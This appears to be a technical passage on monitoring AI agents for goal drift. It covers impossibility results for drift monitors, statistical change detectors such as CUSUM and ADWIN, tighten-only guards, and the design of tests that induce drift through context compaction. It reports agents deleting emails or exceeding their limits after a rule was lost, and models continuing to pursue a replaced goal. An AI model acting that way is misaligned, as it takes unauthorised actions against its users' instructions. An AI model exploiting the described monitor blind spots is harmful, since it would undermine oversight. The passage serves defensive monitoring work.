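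When only the user can update the declared scope, it widens if the manager asks for more work but not if the agent decides to do more. If the agent could update the scope itself, it could add "clean up the regional data" to its plan, and the signal would no longer count its edits to the database, even though nobody had approved them. Auto mode takes the stricter approach, treating whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

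This rule can fail when one agent delegates work to another, because the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. The second agent's judge would then treat a drifted instruction as a legitimate request. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction at the handover, when the judge can still compare it with the user's message.

For most operators, the safest reference is probably the user's request together with a declared scope. Earlier runs that someone has checked can show how much variation is normal within that scope.

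### What the SUSTech argument rules out

In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, a paper from the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove two separate impossibility results, neither of which rules out a useful detector that is sometimes wrong. The headline of Rijo's November 2026 report on the paper, *No algorithm can certify AI agents keep their goals, SUSTech paper argues*, suggests the broader conclusion that the search for a reliable detector is hopeless.

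Their theorem is about predicting an agent's future behavior from its program. It covers deterministic systems that can run forever with unlimited memory, in a fixed environment and with a fixed goal. A system is safe if it keeps that goal at every future step. According to the theorem, no algorithm can, given the description of any such system, finish and correctly determine whether the system is safe.

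The proof constructs an agent that simulates another program, one instruction per step. The agent pursues its assigned goal while the simulated program is running and permanently switches to a different goal if the program stops. So the agent keeps its goal forever if and only if the program never stops. An algorithm that could determine whether any given agent of this kind keeps its goal could also determine whether any given program stops. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve.

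The theorem doesn't apply to a limited number of steps, since under its assumptions someone could check the next 400 steps by simulating them. It also doesn't cover detecting drift that has already begun. In the proof's example, the agent starts taking a different action when it switches goals, so a monitor that knew the assigned goal would detect the change immediately.

The other result, Proposition 1, matters more for a guard that watches a run. It makes two assumptions:

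1. Two possible runs leave exactly the same record, but the agent has drifted in one and not in the other.
2. The monitor's answer depends only on that record.

The monitor must then give both runs the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding monitors that read the same record doesn't help. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that must update a particular service but can reach it only through an alias. A hidden setting determines which service the alias leads to, and every response looks the same either way. Verified information about the service's identity would let the monitor tell the two runs apart.

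Li and colleagues state that the first assumption has to be established for each deployment. It does not hold for the database edits in the finance run if the monitor has the manager's full request and a log of what the agent changed. But compaction can make it hold. If the monitor reads only the summary and what follows, the records could be identical whether the manager prohibited or allowed changes to the source data. Keeping the original request where the monitor can read it prevents this.

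The proposition rules out a monitor that is right about every run, but not one with a small error rate. If σ stands for a possible record, the lowest error rate that any monitor can achieve is

sum over all σ of min( P(σ and drift), P(σ and no drift) ).

Suppose 2% of runs leave the same ambiguous record, the agent has drifted in a quarter of them, and every other record shows whether it has drifted. The best monitor would treat all the ambiguous runs as faithful and be wrong in 0.5% of runs. If every run left the same record, a monitor could only guess, as in the proof by Wu and colleagues. Proposition 1 doesn't show where a real deployment lies between these extremes. Li and colleagues accept that statistical detectors can be useful when validated under stated conditions.

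They also calculate how often to check an agent against an outside reference. Let p be the lowest probability that a unit of work is correct, given that everything before it was correct. The longest stretch between checks that remains entirely correct with probability at least τ is

L = ln τ / ln p, rounded down.

With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, L is 13, a figure that Rijo's summary highlights. But Li and colleagues chose these values only as an illustration. With p = 0.999 and τ = 0.9, L would be 105. A unit can also be a whole cycle of editing and testing instead of a single tool call. An operator who measures p only on early work could set the checks too far apart, because p has to hold for the whole run and gradual drift may lower it later.

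## Choosing and setting a change detector

An operator who has a signal and a reference still needs a rule for deciding when the signal has moved far enough to count as a change. Many of these rules come from research on concept drift, which studies when a data stream stops matching what a model learned. For example, a spam filter trained on last year's email gets worse as spammers change their wording. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reviews more than 130 publications on the subject.

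Unlike the spam filter, which stays the same while the world changes, a drifting agent changes its behaviour even when its task stays the same, as in the finance run. The detectors still apply because they need only a stream of numbers. But engineers usually use them to decide when to retrain a model on recent data, and doing that with a drifting agent would mean accepting the drift as normal.

### Five detectors and their settings

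CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is the oldest of the five. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for quality control. Let x(t) be the score at step t, measured in standard deviations above the average for faithful behaviour. The detector starts at S(0) = 0 and computes

S(t) = max( 0, S(t−1) + x(t) − K ),

with an alarm when S(t) exceeds a threshold H. The allowance K is subtracted at every step so that ordinary fluctuations drain away instead of piling up. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, set K to half the shift that the operator wants to detect, so an allowance of 0.25 suits a shift of half a standard deviation. The results depend heavily on both settings. As Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017), in *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods*, point out, a lower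 allowance brings faster detection but more false alarms.

CUSUM needs the normal average in advance. Page-Hinkley, a variant, estimates it from the stream:

m(t) = m(t−1) + x(t) − average of all scores so far − δ,

with an alarm when m(t) rises more than λ above its lowest value so far. Here δ is the allowance and λ the threshold. This is convenient when nobody has measured normal behaviour, but the average includes any drift that has already happened. The version in *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) can also discount older deviations, which makes it quicker to forget a long series of small ones.

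DDM, the Drift Detection Method, counts errors. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, track the share p of outputs that were wrong after i outputs, and its standard deviation s = √( p(1−p)/i ). The detector remembers the values p_min and s_min from the point where p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when

p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min,

and reports drift when the 2 becomes a 3. The rule relies on an approximation that needs more than 30 outputs.

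Suppose a model gets 10 of its first 100 outputs wrong, so that s is 0.03. The warning level is then 0.16 and the drift level 0.19. If the error rate doubles to 20%, p + s reaches the warning level after about 48 more outputs but the drift level only after about 225, because the early outputs keep the overall error rate down. This delays detection even more when the error rate rises slowly. Gama and colleagues used one artificial dataset with gradual drift. On that dataset, adding the detector cut a decision tree's error from 20.5% to 10.9%, but a neural network's only from 23.3% to 22.5%. On one of the datasets with abrupt drift, the network's error fell from 48.9% to 1.9%.

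EDDM, the Early Drift Detection Method, measures the distance between errors instead, which is meant to make it more sensitive to slow change. It adds twice the standard deviation to the average distance, then divides this sum by the highest value it has reached. One software version, documented in scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift detection.EDDM*, gives a warning when the ratio falls below 0.95 and signals drift when it falls below 0.90. For example, if errors come every 10 outputs on average, with a standard deviation of 9, the sum is 28. If that is the highest sum so far, a later fall below 25.2 counts as drift. Pesaranghader and colleagues warn that EDDM may raise many alarms early on, when the distances between errors are still small.

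ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, compares old data with new without a fixed window size. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proved limits on its rates of false alarms and missed changes. It keeps a window of the last n values and tries the possible ways of cutting it into an older part of n₀ values and a newer part of n₁. It raises an alarm if, for any cut, the averages of the two parts differ by at least

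ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

δ is the tolerated error rate, and the n inside the logarithm corrects for testing many cuts. After an alarm, ADWIN discards old values until the two parts agree again. It uses more memory and computation than the other four, but this hardly matters for an agent that takes a few seconds per step.

### When nobody says whether a step was right

DDM and EDDM work only if something reports whether each output was right. CUSUM, Page-Hinkley and ADWIN accept any number, although concept-drift researchers often run them on errors too. Lu and colleagues describe error-based detectors as the largest group.

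Gama and colleagues assume that the correct answer, or label, arrives after each decision, as it does when a model predicts tomorrow's electricity price. An agent's steps rarely get labels. In the finance run, nobody marks the database correction at step 170 as wrong, and the manager may notice it a week later or not at all. The agent's final result may be checkable, but only after the run is over. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls error monitoring impractical when labels arrive this late.

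An operator could let a judge model supply the labels. Dubey measured one such judge, which flagged 55% of the cases it should have flagged and 5% of those it should not. If those rates held for single steps, an agent whose share of wrong steps rose from 0% to 50% would appear to rise from 5% to 30%. DDM could still detect a rise of that size, but small rises would be hard to detect. The judge's errors also depended on the kind of failure. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases in which the agent had absorbed corrupted material.

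Ordinary code can label a few kinds of step immediately. Dubey's programs recomputed the total that an agent had stated and checked whether each tool result had a form that the tool can produce. The check on totals and another for missing tool calls together caught 96% of failures in one set of runs and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. Where such a check exists, an operator should act on a single failure rather than wait for an error rate to rise. Most of what an agent does has no such check, which leaves CUSUM, Page-Hinkley and ADWIN.

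### A slow rise worked through CUSUM

Suppose an agent's score is 0 on average while it is faithful, and then rises by 0.01 standard deviations per step from the start of the drift. With an allowance of 0.25 and no noise, the sum stays at zero for the first 25 steps, since the score hasn't yet outgrown the allowance. After that each step adds a little more than the one before:

| Steps since drift began | Score | Added at this step | Sum S |
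|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 35 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.10 |
| 55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 4.65 |
| 65 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 8.20 |
| 75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 12.75 |
| 82 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 16.53 |

A threshold of 8 therefore gives an alarm at step 65, and a threshold of 16 at step 82. Noise in real scores can move the alarm a dozen steps or more either way, but at least half of all runs would have an alarm by these steps.

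Doubling the threshold costs 17 steps of delay, and what it buys is a much longer average time to a false alarm. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. With Δ for the average score minus the allowance, and b = H + 1.166, it is

average steps to an alarm = ( e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1 ) / (2Δ²).

For a faithful agent the average score is 0, so Δ is −0.25. With H = 8, b is 9.166 and the result is

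( e^4.583 − 4.583 − 1 ) / 0.125 = ( 97.8 − 5.583 ) / 0.125 ≈ 738 steps.

With H = 16, b is 17.166 and the result is

( e^8.583 − 8.583 − 1 ) / 0.125 = ( 5,340 − 9.583 ) / 0.125 ≈ 42,600 steps.

The time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay in detecting a slow rise grows only with the threshold's square root. A high threshold is therefore worth the added delay, at least when runs are long enough for the detector to catch the rise before they end.

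For a guard that never relaxes, the operator has to convert this average into the share of faithful runs that the guard restricts. False alarms from a CUSUM come at roughly random times, so that share is about 1 − e^(−n/A) for a run of n steps and an average time A. In runs of 400 steps, a threshold of 8 would wrongly restrict about 42% of faithful agents, and a threshold of 16 about 1%. To keep the share at 1% in runs of 5,000 steps, the operator would need an average of about 500,000 steps. A threshold of 21 provides that, and it would detect the slow rise at step 90. (If a limit has to hold for runs of any length, the kind of evidence covered by Ville's inequality is the alternative.)

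The same formula gives the delay for a sudden shift that then stays constant. For a shift of 0.5, Δ is +0.25, and the average delay is 29 steps with a threshold of 8 and 61 with a threshold of 16. Shifts smaller than the allowance take far longer to detect. A drift that stops at 0.2 would never raise the sum above zero without noise. Noise lets the sum reach the threshold of 16, but this takes 570 steps on average.

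*Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on memory reuse by agents, notes that analyses of badly matched CUSUMs usually assume that the score exceeds the allowance after the change. This may not hold for a drifting agent. If the agent does less and less, as o3-mini did in parts of Vending-Bench, its score may fall, and a sum that tracks only rises will take longer to raise an alarm than it would on a faithful run. Adding a second sum for falls solves this but halves the average time to a false alarm. Neither sum reacts if the agent becomes erratic while its average score stays the same. In a test in Chang's *Trivium* (2026), a detector that used squared deviations detected a change in variance that left the ordinary signal at its usual level.

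### Single steps, short windows and every possible split

A simpler guard might raise an alarm whenever a single score exceeds three standard deviations. On a faithful run this happens about once in 740 steps, the same rate as CUSUM with a threshold of 8, so the two can be compared fairly. On the slow rise, the average score reaches 3 only at step 300, but noise carries single scores over the limit earlier, and half of all runs would have an alarm by about step 95. CUSUM is still well ahead, at step 65. Lowering the false-alarm rate would also delay detection more with the single-score rule than with CUSUM.

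Comparing two adjacent windows of 20 steps is worse. On the slow rise their averages always differ by 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. The standard error of that difference, meaning its typical size by chance alone, is

√( 1/20 + 1/20 ) = 0.32.

The drift is therefore smaller than the noise in the comparison, and it stays so however long the rise goes on.

Longer windows help twice over, because the difference between them grows while the standard error shrinks. If the window holds all n steps since the drift began and the cut is in the middle, the averages differ by 0.005n and the standard error is 2/√n:

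| Steps in both windows | Difference in averages | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 150 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 7.1 |

An operator doesn't know beforehand whether to expect a jump in the last ten steps or a slide over the last two hundred. ADWIN searches over all splits of its window, so the operator doesn't have to choose one in advance. The search includes splits near the end of the window, which suit the jump, and splits in the middle, which suit the slide.

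Searching over many splits slows detection, however. Each extra split is another chance of a false alarm, so ADWIN's formula sets the threshold ε high enough to limit false alarms across all splits and for any distribution of values between 0 and 1. To use it on the slow rise, the operator must first rescale the scores to that range. If one standard deviation becomes 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the difference first exceeds ε at about step 440, later than every other method here that gives an alarm. Common software versions use a less conservative formula that takes the measured variance into account, and they would detect the rise sooner.

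| Method | Alarm on the slow rise, ignoring noise | Average steps to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, threshold 8 | Step 65 | 738 |
| CUSUM, threshold 16 | Step 82 | 42,600 |
| Page-Hinkley, threshold 16, drift from the first step | Step 131 | – |
| Single score above 3 | Step 300 | 741 |
| ADWIN, cautious formula | About step 440 | – |
| Two adjacent 20-step windows, limit of three standard errors | Never | – |

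Page-Hinkley does badly here because the run contains no faithful steps, so its running average rises half as fast as the values it monitors. If 300 faithful steps came first and the threshold were 8, it would need about 69 steps to detect the drift, almost as few as CUSUM.

Published tests consistently show that ADWIN is slow to detect gradual change. In *When to Retrain* (2026), it triggered no retraining in any of 27 settings with gradual drift where the prediction model also learned from every new example. That learning kept the errors too stable for ADWIN to react. When the model did not learn, the errors climbed, but ADWIN still triggered only 30% of the retraining allowed. In *AdaptLSTM* (2026), which forecast cloud workloads, ADWIN and DDM never raised an alarm in four drift scenarios, while Page-Hinkley raised one in each. The typical forecast error was about 0.17, which leaves little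 room for a difference in error large enough to trigger ADWIN. *FLAME* (Mavromatis, De Feo and Khan, 2024) nevertheless describes ADWIN as effective for gradual drift because its window can grow long.

None of these streams came from an agent. Pesaranghader and colleagues found that no detector was best in every setting. The choice may also matter less than it seems. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) replaced its own detector with Page-Hinkley, tuned to raise no more false alarms than the original, and the results were statistically indistinguishable. Most of the system's gain came from its response after an alarm. CUSUM is the sensible default for an agent with a score that someone has measured on faithful runs. Page-Hinkley is a fallback when no such measurement exists, and ADWIN suits a review of finished logs, where delay doesn't matter.

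### Steps that depend on one another

Siegmund's formula assumes that each score is independent of the last and follows a bell curve. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that a deployed language model should be treated as a process in which every interaction depends on the ones before it. An agent that has just made a risky edit will probably make another, because both edits belong to the same piece of work.

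Even moderate correlation between scores makes false alarms much more frequent. If the correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.5 and halves with each further step, the variance of a long sum is three times that of independent scores. Dividing both 2Kb and 2K² in the formula by three roughly corrects for this, and the average time to a false alarm with a threshold of 16 then falls from 42,600 steps to about 300. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* reports the same problem in practice, with a detector that raised about ten times too many alarms when it processed correlated measurements one at a time.

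That paper's remedy was to average the measurements in blocks of 100 and run Page-Hinkley on the averages. In the agent example above, blocks of 20 steps would be enough, because the correlation between neighbouring averages is only about 0.04. But a run of 400 steps then gives only 20 averages, and the detector can raise an alarm only at the end of a block.

Another remedy keeps every step. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, describe methods that subtract what the previous value predicts and monitor the remainder. With a correlation of 0.5, the remainder is

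r(t) = x(t) − 0.5 × x(t−1).

The remainders are independent, so the formula works again once they are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. But subtracting half the previous score also removes half of a slow rise. With the same allowance and a threshold of 16, the alarm on the slow rise moves from step 82 to step 117. The closer the factor is to 1, the more of the drift the subtraction removes, which is how Dubey's monitor missed slow goal drift. An operator should estimate the factor from faithful runs and keep it fixed, because re-estimating it during a drifting run may count the drift as correlation.

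When the pattern of dependence is unknown, resampling avoids having to model it. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) cuts normal data into blocks, which preserve the dependence inside them, and joins randomly chosen blocks into artificial streams. It then adjusts the CUSUM limit until those streams give the intended average time to a false alarm. Resampling also helps with lopsided scores, such as a risk score that is nearly always zero and sometimes high. In *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009), an ordinary CUSUM on right-skewed data ran much longer than intended before a false alarm, while limits set by resampling brought the time close to the target of 200 observations. For a one-way guard, the operator should still set the limit from whole faithful runs, as for any latched alarm.

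### Phases of work

Faithful agents also change what they do when a task enters a new phase, and a CUSUM can't distinguish that change from drift. The move from reading to editing, which raised risk from 0.1 to 0.4, caused a false alarm with Chitan's frozen baseline and would cause one with a CUSUM too. With a standard deviation of 0.1, each edit adds 3 to the sum, which exceeds even a threshold of 16 at the sixth edit.

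Letting the baseline follow the agent reduces false alarms but can hide slow drift. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated a group of agents that keep learning as the correct answers to some questions change. A chart with fixed limits repeatedly flagged this healthy learning. A chart based on the latest 200 rounds did not. It caught a planted agent that turned against the group in ten rounds, but missed one that did so over 800. They conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. The agent it missed was adversarial, but the limits would have moved in the same way for an honest agent drifting as slowly.

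An operator can reduce the trade-off by using information from outside the score. The log records which tool the agent called, so each step can have the baseline of its own kind of work:

x(t) = ( score − average for this kind of step ) / standard deviation for this kind of step.

The edits in the example then correctly score 0. The categories must come from the log, not the agent's own account, or the agent could explain away its drift. This correction also hides drift in which the agent does too much of one kind of work or does it in the wrong place. A separate CUSUM on the share of steps outside the declared scope covers that case, since no phase of faithful work should raise that share.

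### Runs too short to learn from

A baseline learned from the start of a run is often too imprecise for a sensitive detector. With 25 independent scores, the estimated average is typically off by 0.2 standard deviations. In about one run in six, it is too low by at least that much, so every faithful step appears at least 0.2 too high, which uses up most or all of the allowance of 0.25. At a threshold of 16, the average time to a false alarm then drops from 42,600 steps to 570 or fewer. With 400 scores, the typical error is 0.05, and an underestimate of that size reduces the average time to about 11,900 steps. Dependence between steps makes the baseline less precise, because 25 similar steps carry less information than 25 independent ones.

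Rank-based methods have a different limit. If a detector uses only a new value's rank among earlier ones, the highest of ten values can't look very unusual. *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (2019) gives the smallest reference sample that allows such a detector to raise an alarm. A CUSUM can work with a smaller sample than a single-step rule because it combines several moderately high values.

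The practical approach is to measure the baseline on many checked runs of the same kind and freeze it before the new run begins. Mavromatis and colleagues chose detector settings that raised no alarm during twelve months of training data and kept them for the remaining 80 months. For agents, several hundred separate runs are a better test than one long run, because a guard has to work afresh on each run. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes thresholds that require a known distribution as impractical for generative AI and develops a betting method with weaker requirements, which may eventually reduce the calibration needed.

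Whatever its baseline, an accumulating monitor can't detect a failure if the run ends before it has gathered enough evidence. Dubey tested the monitor on one outside collection of 771 failed agent runs, 61% of which ended within three steps of the failure's onset. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught fewer than 5% of the failures. Short runs need rules about single actions, such as a ban on writing to the source data.

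### Joining a detector to a one-way guard

CUSUM's floor at zero and a guard that never relaxes prevent different mistakes. The floor keeps an agent's earlier faithful steps from offsetting later drift. Without it, the sum would sink to about −250 during 1,000 faithful steps, and an alarm on the slow rise would come 257 steps after the drift began instead of 82. The one-way guard stops an agent from regaining permissions by behaving well for a while.

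With a CUSUM alone, an alarm can clear after the agent returns to normal. If the agent returned to normal right after the alarm at step 82, the sum would fall by 0.25 per step and be back below the threshold of 16 three steps later.

The two fit together if the detector may reset and the restriction may not. Let L be the guard's restriction level, starting at 0, and let each level permit only actions that the level below also permits. After each step:

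1. Compute S = max( 0, S + x − K ).
2. If S > H, raise L by one and set S back to 0.
3. Otherwise leave L as it is.

Nothing lowers L before the run ends, so the guard is strictly tighten-only. The reset in the second line makes each further restriction depend on new evidence. Without it, a sum that had just passed 16 would pass it again at the next step, and a single episode could raise L to its maximum within a few steps. On the slow rise with a threshold of 16, L would increase at steps 82, 106 and 124 if the agent kept drifting at the same rate. If the agent recovered at step 82, L would stay at 1, and another increase would be as unlikely as a false alarm on any faithful run.

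After an alarm, the guard should reset the sum but keep the reference. DDM clears its record of the lowest error rate, and ADWIN drops the older data. This suits a model that is about to be retrained, but in a guard it would make the drifted behaviour the new reference.

The restriction also changes the signal. An agent that loses write access may try the same edit five times, and the failed calls can raise its score enough to trigger a second alarm unrelated to drift. The operator should therefore run faithful agents under each restriction level beforehand and store a baseline for each level. If that is too much work, the score can exclude calls that the guard blocked.

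## Designing a test of drift detection without an adversary

An operator who adds a change detector to a tighten-only guard still has to test whether the combination detects drift. A sound test needs labels that don't depend on the guard, long runs without an attacker, control runs, a set of attacks, and several versions of the guard to compare. For most of the test, the agent should work on a copy of the data while the guard records its alarms but restricts nothing. If the guard blocked the agent's first write to the database, the operator couldn't see how the drift would have continued or when a later alarm would have come.

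### Labelling the drift

The operator first writes down what counts as drift, without using anything the guard tracks. For the finance run, the rule could be that any write outside the report is drift unless the manager asked for it. "The agent has read sensitive data and used the network" would be a bad rule for a guard that records those two things, because the guard's output would match the labels by construction, which is a weakness of *SafetyDrift*.

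At least two people then read each log without seeing the guard's alarms. They decide whether the agent drifted, and mark the step where the drift started and the first harmful step, meaning the first whose damage nobody can easily undo. In the finance run, the drift starts at step 170, and the first harmful step might be step 210, where the agent merges two customers. Software is a poor substitute for these raters. Dubey cites a result in which automatic methods found the step that caused a failure only 14.2% of the time.

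Two raters will rarely choose the same starting step for gradual drift. Each can give the earliest and latest plausible start, and the operator can calculate every delay from both. If the best version of the guard depends on which start is used, the labels are too vague to choose between versions. Runs on which the raters disagree should stay in the test as a separate group. For HINTBench, Wang and colleagues kept only runs that all three raters accepted. This makes the labels more reliable but removes borderline cases, which are probably common in gradual drift.

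A simulated environment allows a further check. *The Missing Boundary* took its labels from the recorded state of the environment. A language model that couldn't see those labels also judged each run separately and named the earliest bad turn. The two methods agreed on all 500 runs in two of the experiments. But the labels count only unauthorised actions that take effect, so in a live test, an action the guard blocked would not count as drift, and the label would depend on the guard.

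### Collecting runs that drift

The most convincing evidence comes from ordinary jobs that run as long as those the guard will face and in which nobody induced the drift. But drift may be rare in such jobs. If 2% of runs drift, the operator needs about 1,500 runs to collect 30 examples, so most tests will also have to induce drift without an attacker.

One way to produce drift without an attacker is to let compaction drop a rule. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated Summer Yue's inbox incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, software compacted it into a summary, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but didn't authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30. The summary had lost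 the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 in which the rule survived (8%). A lost rule leads to drift in only some runs, so raters still have to label each run.

The test should use the same compaction software as the real agents, because losses vary widely. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that compaction kept about 81% of the 269 constraints users had given, but dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as specifications of what to build. On 126 constraints from GitHub issues, no compactor that Wang and colleagues tested kept more than 28.6%. On one of their datasets, the best compactors kept about 90% of constraints at 10,000 tokens but a smaller share in longer histories, so a test with short histories may lose few rules.

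The agent also needs a chance to break the lost rule. In six kinds of task in *The Missing Boundary*, agents exceeded their limits in 55% of runs when the summary omitted the limits and a forbidden action was available, but in none when no such action was available. With the limits intact and the action available, agents still exceeded them in 9% of runs, so a tester can't assume that an agent with its full instructions will stay within its limits. The same paper also reports a rate of 0% with intact limits, but that result comes from ten other kinds of task.

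A tester can also induce drift with an ambiguous subtask, such as asking the finance agent to make the region names consistent without saying where. In Menon and colleagues' trading simulation, GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt didn't explicitly cover the stocks it already held, but the wording made little difference to most other models. The tester has to record the intended meaning before the runs begin, or raters may label a reasonable interpretation as drift.

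The tester can also give an agent the history of a weaker agent that has already drifted, as Menon and colleagues did with GPT-4o mini. Only their version with a planned change of goal suits this test, because the other contains pressure messages. These runs need separate scores because they may contain no faithful steps for a guard to learn a baseline from.

When an agent loses a rule, it often commits one obvious breach, such as a bulk deletion. To produce gradual drift, the tester probably needs tasks that let the agent go a little further each time, such as working through a database with hundreds of slightly inconsistent records. The raters can then mark each drift as sudden or gradual, and the operator can report the two groups separately.

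### Control runs

The most important control is a faithful run of the same task and length. The closest match comes from copying a run just before compaction and continuing it twice, once with a summary that keeps the rule and once with one that omits it. Both copies have the same history up to that point, so a monitor can't score well merely by recognising risky kinds of task, as the monitor in *SafetyDrift* probably did.

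*Governance Decay* compares four versions of the same situation, with the policy present, compacted, absent, or pinned so that it stays in the context. The version without a policy shows how often the agent would take the action anyway. Filler of the same length, which Ding and colleagues used as a control, can show whether length alone triggers the guard.

In another control, the user changes the task. Suppose the manager writes "fix the database as well" at step 165. The agent then starts editing the database, as in the drifting run, but now it has permission. A guard that raises an alarm in both runs is failing to distinguish drift from a change the user authorized.

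When a user changes the task during a run, the raters have to judge the agent against the new request. Menon and colleagues replaced the agent's goal after 15 steps by editing its standing instructions without announcing the change, and Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. An agent that did the same after a user openly changed the task would have drifted. Their experiment also applied pressure throughout, which a test without an attacker should leave out.

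### Attacks as a check on the guard

A guard that misses every case of drift may be unable to detect drift, or it may be misconfigured. Adding some attacks to the test, such as those from AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, helps to tell which. If the guard catches the attacks but not the drift, it works but doesn't cover drift. If it misses both, the operator should check the installation before drawing any conclusion about drift.

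Some of the attacks should use only ordinary tools, like those in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*. The operator should report detection rates for attacks and drift separately, because a guard that caught all 90 attacks in a test but none of the 10 cases of drift would have a combined detection rate of 90%.

### Comparing versions on the same logs

Because the guard has only recorded its alarms, the operator can replay the same logs through several versions of it:

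| Version | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Guard as shipped | How well the product detects drift |
| Latching off | How much longer latching keeps faithful agents restricted |
| Fixed reference | Whether drift stands out from the original behaviour |
| Moving reference | Whether the reference absorbs gradual drift |
| CUSUM on the guard's own signal | Whether the signal contains evidence that the guard's rule misses |

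In a replay, turning latching off cannot change when the first alarm comes, so if the timing changes, the test has a bug. If CUSUM catches drifts that the guard misses, the guard's rule is probably at fault. If both miss a drift, the signal probably doesn't respond to that kind of drift.

The comparison is fair only if every version has the same false-alarm rate, with thresholds set on separate runs. In the simulation of changing tool use in *From Admission to Invariants*, the moving reference absorbed part of the drift, yet its final score of 0.270 was higher than the 0.217 measured against the frozen reference. These scores don't establish which reference detects drift better, because every reported scenario contained drift and there were no faithful runs of equal length from which to set a threshold for each score.

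Replaying the same logs also makes small differences between versions easier to detect. Suppose two versions disagree on 12 of 100 drifting runs, and one is right on 10 of the 12. If neither version were better, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time.

### What the 2026 detector benchmark offers

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, published in June 2026, provides much of the machinery for such a test. It adds known drift to real data streams as follows:

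1. Shuffle the stream to remove any drift it already contains.
2. Choose a random starting point between 50% and 80% of the way through.
3. Alter the data from there on, for instance by swapping the labels of one class. For gradual drift, the share of altered data rises steadily from 0 to 100%.
4. Count an alarm as correct if it comes after the drift starts and within a set delay after the drift is complete. Count every other alarm as false.
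5. Repeat this 50 times for each dataset and type of drift.

The benchmark covers 14 detectors, seven datasets and four types of drift. Each detector's settings for a dataset come from a search on the other six, so no detector is tuned on the data used to test it. The equivalent for agents is to tune on some kinds of task and test on another.

The benchmark's main measures are precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of drifts detected. F1 combines the two. Episode recall counts several alarms during the same drift as one detection. The benchmark also reports false alarms per unit of time and the average detection delay as a fraction of the permitted delay.

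Gradual drift was generally harder to detect than abrupt drift. For example, when the data's columns changed order, ADWIN's recall was 0.55 for abrupt changes and 0.10 for gradual ones. Two other detectors, SEED and STEPD, did best overall. A moving-average detector called GMA had a recall of at least 0.97 in every setting, but a precision of only 0.05 to 0.08, or about 12 to 19 false alarms for each correct one. GMA still ranked first by F1 for one type of gradual drift, but in a tighten-only guard it would restrict almost every run.

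The procedure needs three changes for agents. The test should use whole runs, because shuffling would destroy the order of the steps. An alarm should count as correct only if it comes by the first harmful step, since an alarm after the drift is complete may come too late. The test also needs to include the harder case of many small changes, because the benchmark's gradual drift is a mixture of old and new behaviour.

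The rankings also depend on how detectors are tested. Page-Hinkley was among the worst detectors in the June benchmark, whatever its settings, but Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, found that it kept false alarms low and had a competitive overall score. When they ran three detectors on one stream with gradual drift, DDM scored best when it monitored one prediction model's errors and worst when it monitored another's. A detector's rank on published data is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on an agent's signal.

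After a correct alarm, Iovine and colleagues count further alarms within the same detection window as neither correct nor false. Without this rule, many repeated alarms from a single drift could be counted as false when a guard's latching is turned off.

### What to measure

The results need at least four numbers:

- The share of drifts caught before harm is the number of drifting runs whose first alarm comes after the drift starts but before the first harmful step, divided by all drifting runs.
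- The detection delay is the step of the alarm minus the step where the drift started, reported together with the share of drifts missed.
- False alarms per run are the share of faithful runs with at least one alarm.
- False alarms per 1,000 steps are the number of false alarms divided by the drift-free steps before any alarm, times 1,000.

Here is how they apply to six runs of 400 steps with a latched alarm:

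| Run | Drift starts | First harmful step | First alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 170 | 210 | 195 | Caught before harm, delay 25 |
| B | 170 | 210 | 260 | Caught too late, delay 90 |
| C | 170 | 210 | None | Missed |
| D | 170 | 210 | 90 | False alarm |
| E | None | None | None | Correct |
| F | None | None | 300 | False alarm |

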